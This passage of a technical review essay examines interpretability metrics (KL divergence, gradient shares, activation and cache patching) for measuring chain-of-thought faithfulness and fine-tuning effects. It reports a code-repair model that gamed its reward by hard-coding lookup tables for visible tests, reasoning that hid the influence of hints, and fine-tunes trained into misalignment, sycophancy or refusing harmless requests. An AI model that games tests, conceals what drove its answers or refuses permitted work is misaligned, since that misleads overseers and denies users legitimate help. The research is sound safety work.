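To check the scores, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

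Qwen3-8B also appeared more faithful on the entropy score and both gradient scores. KL-Nec gave the reverse order, because blocking the reasoning changed the DeepSeek model's output more than Qwen3-8B's. All these differences were statistically significant.

This is a weak test, since a score unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time. The two gradient scores aren't independent evidence either. A token can't affect its own prediction, so for a one-token answer all the gradient is split between the prompt and the reasoning, and Grad-Nec equals 1 − Grad-DE.

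It also isn't clear that KL-Nec was wrong. It measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the judges assessed whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Jia and colleagues point out that an answer can depend on reasoning that leaves out an important part of the prompt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that in some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed to mention an influential hint counted as faithful under other tests.

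One of those tests replaces the reasoning with dots and counts how often the answer changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-8B and on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of the DeepSeek model above. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers changed more often on three of four tasks, matching the KL-Nec order. Two of the gaps were small (56% against 54%, and 52% against 47%). The third was large, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right only 26% of the time on that task, so almost any disturbance might have changed its answers. The choice of test could still determine which model looks more faithful.

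KL-Nec can also be low because the reasoning repeats the prompt. If both contain the hint, the model can still use one when the other is blocked, so its answer may not change. Noising misses components for the same reason when either of two inputs is enough on its own. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint more often, so this redundancy could have lowered its KL-Nec.

### KL and entropy in the code-repair model

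The evidence about low entropy comes from a Gemma 3 model that Jia and colleagues trained to fix faulty programs. The model could see some of the tests its code had to pass, and it earned reward for passing them. It often learned to write a lookup table that returned the expected output for each visible test. It ended up passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The training objective had no entropy bonus and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, either of which could have limited sharpening.

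They plotted KL-DE and Grad-DE against the entropy of the answer in the unmasked run. KL-DE depended strongly on entropy, but it didn't consistently rise or fall as entropy increased. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly over the same range. They attribute large KL values partly to the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions.

An invented example with two possible answers shows how this could happen. Sharpening multiplies every logit by 2.5, both with and without the mask.

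| Effect of the mask | Log-odds before sharpening | KL before | Log-odds after sharpening | KL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, less certain | 4 → 2 | 0.073 | 10 → 5 | 0.006 |
| Different answer | 4 → −2 | 2.00 | 10 → −5 | 5.01 |

Sharpening the output distribution cuts the KL divergence by more than 90% when the mask leaves the answer unchanged, but makes it 2.5 times as large when the mask changes the answer. The small-change formula for KL predicts only the decrease. The average over prompts can therefore rise or fall. If the mask changes 10% of the answers, sharpening raises the average from 0.27 to 0.51 nats, but if it changes 1%, sharpening lowers the average from 0.092 to 0.056 nats. In a very sharp model, the average KL divergence depends mostly on how many answers the mask changed.

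However, the plot doesn't prove that entropy distorted the score. A lookup table has to repeat the visible test inputs, which the model can copy from the prompt with near certainty. If the reasoning doesn't contain those inputs, blocking the prompt makes their tokens very unlikely. The KL divergence is then large at low entropy because the answer depends directly on the prompt.

A check that takes little compute would be to save the logits from both runs, divide them by several temperatures and recompute KL-DE. This changes the entropy without changing how the model used the prompt, so any change in the score would have to come from the entropy.

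### Why a gradient share resists saturation

For an answer of one token, with probability p and log-odds L, a gradient share escapes saturation in much the same way as Tan and colleagues' measure. The loss gradient for every token in the prompt and the reasoning contains the same factor, 1 − p, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator of Grad-DE:

Grad-DE = Σ_P ‖∂L/∂e_t‖ / Σ_all ‖∂L/∂e_t‖.

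Suppose the lengths of the log-odds gradients add up to 2 over the prompt and 6 over the reasoning. The loss gradients are smaller by a factor of 1 − p, so they add up to 0.2 and 0.6 at p = 0.9, and to 0.0002 and 0.0006 at p = 0.9999. Grad-DE is 0.25 in both cases because the factor cancels. Activation intensity, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, has no denominator to cancel it.

The vanishing factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, affects the whole network. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the gradient a single token produces during reinforcement learning has a norm between two multiples of 1 − p at every layer. The proof assumes that each layer stretches or shrinks gradients only within fixed limits.

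### What the cancellation doesn't fix

A repaired program has many tokens, each with its own factor 1 − p, so the uncertain ones again dominate the total. Suppose 99 tokens of an answer each have probability 0.999 and draw 20% of their gradient from the prompt, while one token has probability 0.5 and draws 80% from it. If the log-odds gradients are equally large and add without cancelling, Grad-DE is 0.70, mostly because of that one token. If training raises its probability to 0.999 as well, Grad-DE falls to 0.21, even though the prompt's share of each token's gradient has not changed.

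Real training gradients show the same imbalance. Yang, Luo and colleagues updated a Qwen2.5 model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. This changed the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than updating on those tokens alone did. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also found that low-probability tokens had much larger gradients, as long as the model stayed close to the version that generated the answers. Both papers measured gradients with respect to the model's weights, but the factor 1 − p is the same.

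Length also affects Grad-Nec, because each extra token adds to the total for the prompt or the reasoning. If every token's gradient had the same magnitude, a 200-token prompt with 800 tokens of reasoning would give a Grad-Nec of 0.80, and with 3,800 tokens it would be 0.95. A model could therefore score as more faithful just by writing more reasoning. Comparing the average gradient per token or matching the lengths would help.

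Grad-DE's gradient also follows every path from a prompt token to the answer, not just the direct one. These include paths through the internal vectors of the reasoning, which the mask for KL-DE leaves open, so the two scores can disagree even when nothing is saturated. One of the paper's training methods stops gradients from flowing through the answer's attention to the prompt. Computing Grad-DE with and without that block would show how much of it comes from the direct path.

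Gradients also describe only a tiny change to an embedding, while the mask removes a whole route. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient size with the effect of removing components from small transformers. The rank correlation was 0.72 in models that reversed lists of numbers but only 0.27 in models that sorted them. In the sorting models, removing one of the components ranked too high by gradient size lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8, so they seem to compensate for one another. Ye used gradients of the weights in four-layer models, so the figures don't apply here, but a prompt and reasoning that contain the same hint could create the same redundancy.

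Grad-DE looks smooth in the code-repair plot, but this is limited evidence in its favour, because a share that depended only on the number of tokens could look just as smooth.

### Why Jia and colleagues still report KL

Jia and colleagues keep KL as a complementary signal because it still tracks behaviour to some extent. On arithmetic problems with hints, KL-DE generally separated ordinary reinforcement learning from the training methods meant to reduce direct reliance on the prompt. KL also measures how the output changes when a whole route is missing, while a gradient can only estimate that change.

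They also recommend KL when a model's weights are unavailable. This makes sense for a variant in which an open reference model reads the original model's prompt, reasoning and answer, and the researchers mask the reference model's attention. It can't mean masking the original model, since companies that offer models through an interface don't normally let users change the attention.

The reference version of KL-DE tests whether another model can predict the answer from the reasoning without direct access to the prompt. The reference version of KL-Nec is less useful because the score is low when the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, even if the original model needed its reasoning. Jia and colleagues therefore treat it as an auxiliary diagnostic.

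### From masking to patching

Masking attention is related to activation patching, but it removes some of the input to an attention head and spreads the head's attention over the remaining tokens, whereas patching inserts activations from another run. The calculations above also hold for patching, because KL divergence depends only on the two output distributions. We can infer that a patching study of the code-repair model would find the same erratic scores, but Jia and colleagues didn't patch any activations.

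Few studies compare the two methods directly. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used both to study why meaningless filler tokens help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, and found consistent results. But its main masks changed accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, so the results agree mainly in showing no single dominant route.

Masks can also disturb a model in ways that have little to do with the missing information. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues raised this concern in *Thought Anchors* (2025), where they blocked attention to single sentences in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They compared the effects with those of having the model rewrite the reasoning from that sentence on. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of 20 reasoning traces, but the average rank correlation was 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because the rewriting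 method also captures indirect effects and has sampling noise.

Bogdan and colleagues averaged the logarithm of each token's KL divergence, which keeps a few very large values from dominating the result but doesn't remove the effect of sharpening. In the example above, sharpening lowers the logarithm by 2.4 when the mask leaves the answer unchanged and raises it by only 0.9 when the mask changes the answer, so the average would then depend mostly on the unchanged answers.

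For one-token answers, researchers could keep the masks and replace KL with log-odds. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues do something similar in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they use a normalised logit difference to measure how much confidence drops when they corrupt one reasoning step. Suppose blocking the prompt lowers the log-odds from 4 to 2 and blocking the reasoning lowers them from 4 to −2. The drops are 2 and 6, so the prompt's share is 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25. Like the recovered fraction of the logit difference, this share does not change when the logits are rescaled, provided there is only one rival answer. Unlike a gradient share, it measures the effect of removing each route completely. The share would be hard to interpret if blocking one route made the model more certain.

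## Moving activations between a model and its fine-tuned version

The experiments so far, apart from the attention swaps between DPO and RL checkpoints, changed activations within a single model. Cross-model patching runs two models on the same prompt and copies activations from one (the donor) into the other (the recipient). *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this with the usual method, in which one model processes a clean and a corrupted prompt. Cross-model patching suits a model and its fine-tuned version well because they share an architecture and have similar weights, so the recipient can usually use the donor's activations.

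As in the attention swaps, the recovered fraction is 0 at the recipient's own score and 1 at the donor's. Here the two scores come from different models, so a difference in sharpness no longer cancels. Suppose a base model has a logit difference of 2, and tuning only multiplies its logits by 2.5, raising the difference to 5. If this sharpening arises in the last layers, copying earlier activations into the base model leaves the difference at 2, and the fraction is 0. If the sharpening is already present in the copied activations, the difference rises to 5 and the fraction is 1. The fraction therefore doesn't separate pure sharpening from other differences between the models, and its value depends on where in the network the sharpening arises.

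### Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its fine-tuned versions

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the name "cross-model activation patching" in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). The models they studied had to remember which object is in which box. A prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The paper compared the base model Llama-7B with three versions fine-tuned on conversations or arithmetic, none of them trained with preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

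They first looked for the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching, which changes one connection between two components at a time. They scored each connection by the relative change in the correct answer's probability, (p_patched − p_original) / p_original. Like log-probability, this score saturates when the model is nearly certain of the answer. Llama-7B answered only two thirds of the questions correctly, so saturation was probably not a serious problem.

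The resulting circuit has 72 attention heads. To test it, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output and measured accuracy. They did not adjust the circuit for the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | 72-head circuit | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
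| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. In both arithmetic models, the original 72-head circuit alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B, while random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found ones with 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

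They then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. Copying those of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially.

Accuracy is a sensible score for this comparison because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which object ranks first. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the improvement happened inside the name-fetching heads. These heads act directly on the logits, and their outputs include any improvement in the heads that feed them. Copying activations only from the fine-tuned model to the base model tests whether they are sufficient for the improvement, not whether the fine-tuned model needs them.

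### Components located before tuning

If tuning preserves circuits, researchers could locate the important components in advance and train only those. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. On an arithmetic task, training 800 components from Mistral's original circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones, although both beat training the whole model. Training components located in an already fine-tuned copy worked substantially better. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict those components from the model before tuning.

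Chen and colleagues measured how circuits change during training by patching each connection at many checkpoints and recording the absolute change in the logits. They define circuit distance as the total difference in these effects between two checkpoints. This distance was larger for attention than for MLP layers throughout training, and circuits changed substantially even for tasks the models had already mastered.

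Sharpening could account for some of this distance. Suppose two connections have effects of 1.0 and 0.2. Multiplying the logits by 2.5 raises the effects to 2.5 and 0.5, a distance of 1.8, although the first connection is still five times as important. If the two connections had swapped effects, the distance would be only 1.6. The researchers normalise by the largest range of effects, but this removes a change of scale only if they divide each checkpoint's effects by its own range before subtracting. The comparison with random components is better evidence because it relies on task accuracy.

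The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Prakash and colleagues show that the original model's components can still account for most of the tuned model's performance, while Chen and colleagues show that these components aren't necessarily the best ones to train. The growth from 72 to 175 heads is consistent with both results.

### Swapping key-value caches

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) moved a different kind of activation, the key and value vectors that each attention layer computes for every token. Later positions use a token's key and value when they attend to it, and the model stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can affect later ones only through this cache. Swapping it between the two models therefore separates what fine-tuning changed in processing the prompt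 from what it changed in generating the reply.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper calls the unmodified versions "base", but all three were already instruction-tuned, so "original" is clearer here. Each model was fine-tuned with LoRA separately for each of 12 behaviours, and caches were swapped in both directions between the original and fine-tuned versions. A swap covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the reply as it was generated.

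For each behaviour, they sampled 20 replies to each of 43 to 150 prompts and counted how many replies showed it. An AI judge scored the dispositions, and automatic rules scored the other behaviours.

| Type | Trained behaviours | Fine-tune's cache in the original model | Original's cache in the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step when told not to | Mostly appear | Mostly disappear |
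| Dispositions | Broad misalignment after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims | Appear to a substantial degree | Mostly disappear |
| Capabilities | Extracting JSON records, parsing sentences, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation | Mostly don't appear | Mostly remain |

Exceptions included lowercase writing in Qwen2.5, which reached only about 48%, and step-by-step reasoning in Llama, which persisted even without the model's own cache. Misalignment was rare even in the fine-tunes. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tune's full cache and 0% of the time with its own.

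The contrast between conventions and capabilities also reflects how strictly the researchers scored them. An answer in German passes if a detector recognises the language, while a JSON record passes only if every field is correct. If a model had an independent 70% chance of getting each of ten fields right, it would pass on less than 3% of records. Partial transfer of a capability could therefore look like no transfer. Strict scoring doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the capabilities also generally stayed closer to the original model on a second measure, based on the output distributions.

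### KL proximity between two models

Loos and Eberle use this second measure to find which prompt tokens matter, by extending the swapped cache one position at a time. The donor writes a reply, and the recipient processes the same text with the donor's cache for the first k positions. At each later position t of the reply, let q be the patched model's next-token distribution, and let p_F and p_O be those of the fine-tune and the original model with their own caches. The proximity is

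s(k) = D_O(k) / (D_F(k) + D_O(k)), where D_M(k) = average over t of KL(q ‖ p_M).

The score is 0 when the patched model matches the original model and 1 when it matches the fine-tuned version. The divergences are computed after applying the sampling temperature of 0.7 and keeping only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the patched model's probability.

In Qwen2.5, proximity rose in a few jumps. For several behaviours, it rose at tokens of the system prompt and chat template, while the user's words made little difference. For the dispositions, the last prompt token added a large shift. All the training examples share these tokens, which may be why fine-tuning stores so much of the behaviour there.

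Loos and Eberle warn that proximity needn't match behaviour, since it compares distributions along a fixed text rather than testing what the model would write freely. They also point out that proximity can change when a patch moves the output away from both models. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the fine-tune gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. A patch that yields 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 scores exactly 0.5, although it puts most of the probability on a token that neither model would normally choose. Reporting D_F and D_O separately would reveal this.

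Sharpening in either model distorts the scale. The next table shows invented log-odds of the fine-tuned model's preferred token after the temperature adjustment, with all the probability on two tokens.

| Case | Original | Patched | Fine-tune | Share of the way in log-odds | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sharp models | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sharper fine-tune, patch carries half the difference | −2 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
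| Sharper fine-tune, patched run unchanged | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Sharper original, patch carries half the difference | −6 | −2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A patch that carries half the difference in log-odds can score 0.19 or 0.81, depending on which model is sharper. Proximity can also fall from 0.50 to 0.16 because the fine-tune has become more certain, even if the patched run hasn't changed. Comparing proximity between behaviours is therefore risky when some fine-tunes are sharper than others. Comparing positions within one sweep is safer, because the two reference models stay the same, but a sudden jump could still be a gradual change in log-odds that crosses zero.

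Averaging KL divergence over positions adds to the problem, because a few positions may determine the result. Once a reply has begun in German, the original model will also continue it in German, so the two models may differ sharply at the first few words and hardly at all afterwards. KL divergence can be very large between sharply peaked distributions, as the code-repair results suggested.

Keeping only the likely tokens can remove the positions that matter most. The researchers presumably renormalise all three distributions over the remaining tokens, which ensures that the divergences can't be negative. In that case, any position where the patched model gives one token at least 90% adds nothing to either distance, because only that token remains. If the patched model gives "Der" a probability of 95%, the fine-tune 99% and the original 1%, that position has no effect on the measure, although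 it is strong evidence that the behaviour transferred. More positions drop out as the patched model's distributions get sharper.

The temperature test suggested for the edge scores would help here too. If a jump disappears once the two models have the same average entropy, it depends on the difference in sharpness.

### Scores based on rank

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) avoided differences of scale by using only the order of the answers. Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and recorded the log-odds of "AI" against "human". Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation of these log-odds was 0.61 to 2.89 nats in the tuned models, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models.

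The score, called d′, starts from the share of human–AI pairs in which the AI text gets the higher log-odds. This share is the AUC, and

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means that the model tends to order the texts the wrong way round. Multiplying all the log-odds by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves d′ unchanged.

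Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the d′ of Apertus 1.5 8B on textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. Laubrock swapped residual-stream activations between the two versions after layer 16. Giving the SFT model the base model's activations at the question, which came after the text, raised its d′ to 0.41. Doing the same at the text itself did not help. By the middle of the network, the difference seems to lie in how the model uses the text to answer the question.

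The reverse swap lowered the base model's d′ to −0.42, far below the SFT model's own score, for a recovered fraction of 1.8. Sharpening can't change the order of the texts, so the mixture of two models must sometimes behave unlike either. Laubrock notes that small disturbances can easily reorder texts when a model is close to chance. A scale that runs from one model to the other, such as KL proximity, can't represent this kind of result well.

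Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, also used rank, but patched within each model. They studied the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They ran each model on an instruction, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", followed by an adjective, and again on only a filler token and the adjective. They then copied the residual stream at the instruction's last token from the first run into the filler token's position in the second, one or two layers at a time, and measured the change in the answer's reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second).

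They also measured the answer's logit, but relied mainly on its rank because a large activation can raise every token's logit. In all the versions, patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each alone. The tuned versions used similar layers to one another, but different ones from the base model, and the effects of patching them were more spread out.

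Reciprocal rank can make the joint effect of two patches larger than the sum of their separate effects, even if those effects simply add in the logits. If each patch alone moves the answer from 100th place to 10th, each adds 0.09 to the reciprocal rank, but if both together move it to first, they add 0.99. Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the raw logits, which is better evidence of a real interaction. Their significance tests add little, because they also give extremely small p-values for "pairs" made of one layer patched with itself, where there can be no such excess because a positive effect can't be larger than twice its own size.

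Their tasks allow a cleaner test because the same adjective appears with two instructions, one asking for its antonym and the other for its comparative. For "big", one could measure the logit of "small" minus that of "bigger". If the excess remained in this difference, patching one layer or group of heads at a time could miss components that work only together. Swapping a key-value cache avoids that risk because it replaces all the layers at once.

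### Sampled behaviour as a score

Counting how often a behaviour appears in sampled replies requires no target token, foil token or token probabilities. It also covers refusals and misaligned answers however they are worded, and measures something users would notice. For behaviours that develop over a whole reply, no single token seems able to replace the count.

It takes a lot of compute, however. The main experiment by Loos and Eberle has 216 combinations of behaviour, model, direction and amount of cache, each with 860 to 3,000 replies, for a total of roughly 190,000 to 650,000. Repeating this for every token position would take far more compute, so a less demanding measure such as KL proximity is attractive for the sweep.

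The sampling settings also affect the result. Loos and Eberle sampled the replies with the same temperature (0.7) and 90% cut-off (top-p 0.9). A single choice at the start of a reply could decide whether it is in German.

| Log-odds of starting in German | German replies at temperature 1, all tokens allowed | German replies at temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% |
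| 1 | 73% | 81% |
| −1 | 27% | 19% |
| −2 | 12% | 0% |
| −6 | 0.2% | 0% |

With the second group of settings, the score can change only when the log-odds are between about −1.5 and 1.5. A patch that lowers them from 6 to 2 has no visible effect, while one that lowers them from 2 to −2 seems to remove the behaviour completely. Loos and Eberle found that behaviours usually transferred either to a large extent or not at all. Their sampling settings may have contributed to this, at least for behaviours that depend on an early choice.

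This could also affect their results on training strength. When they trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German with a low learning rate, the behaviour vanished once the fine-tune used the original model's cache. With a learning rate 20 times higher, 86% of replies were still in German. They conclude that the more strongly trained model relies less on its cache, but the cache could matter equally in both. If the swap always lowered the log-odds of German by 6 nats, a fine-tune that started at 4 would drop to −2 and never answer in German, while one that started at 8 would drop to 2 and always do so.

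A change in strength alone is a less likely explanation at the highest learning rates. When the researchers trained all the weights at one such rate, the original model replied in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tune's cache, although the fine-tune itself almost always did. The cache seems to carry less of the behaviour in that case.

Sampled answers can also hide large changes in probability. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) took the SFT checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's solutions to 100 addition problems and cut them off after two thirds. Dalton then asked for the answers from both that checkpoint and the final one, which had also been through DPO and RLVR. The SFT checkpoint got 19% right and the final checkpoint got 20%, but the right answer's average log-probability was −6.8 in the SFT checkpoint and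 −9.9 in the final one. Greater confidence in wrong answers would produce this pattern, and counting right answers can't detect that confidence.
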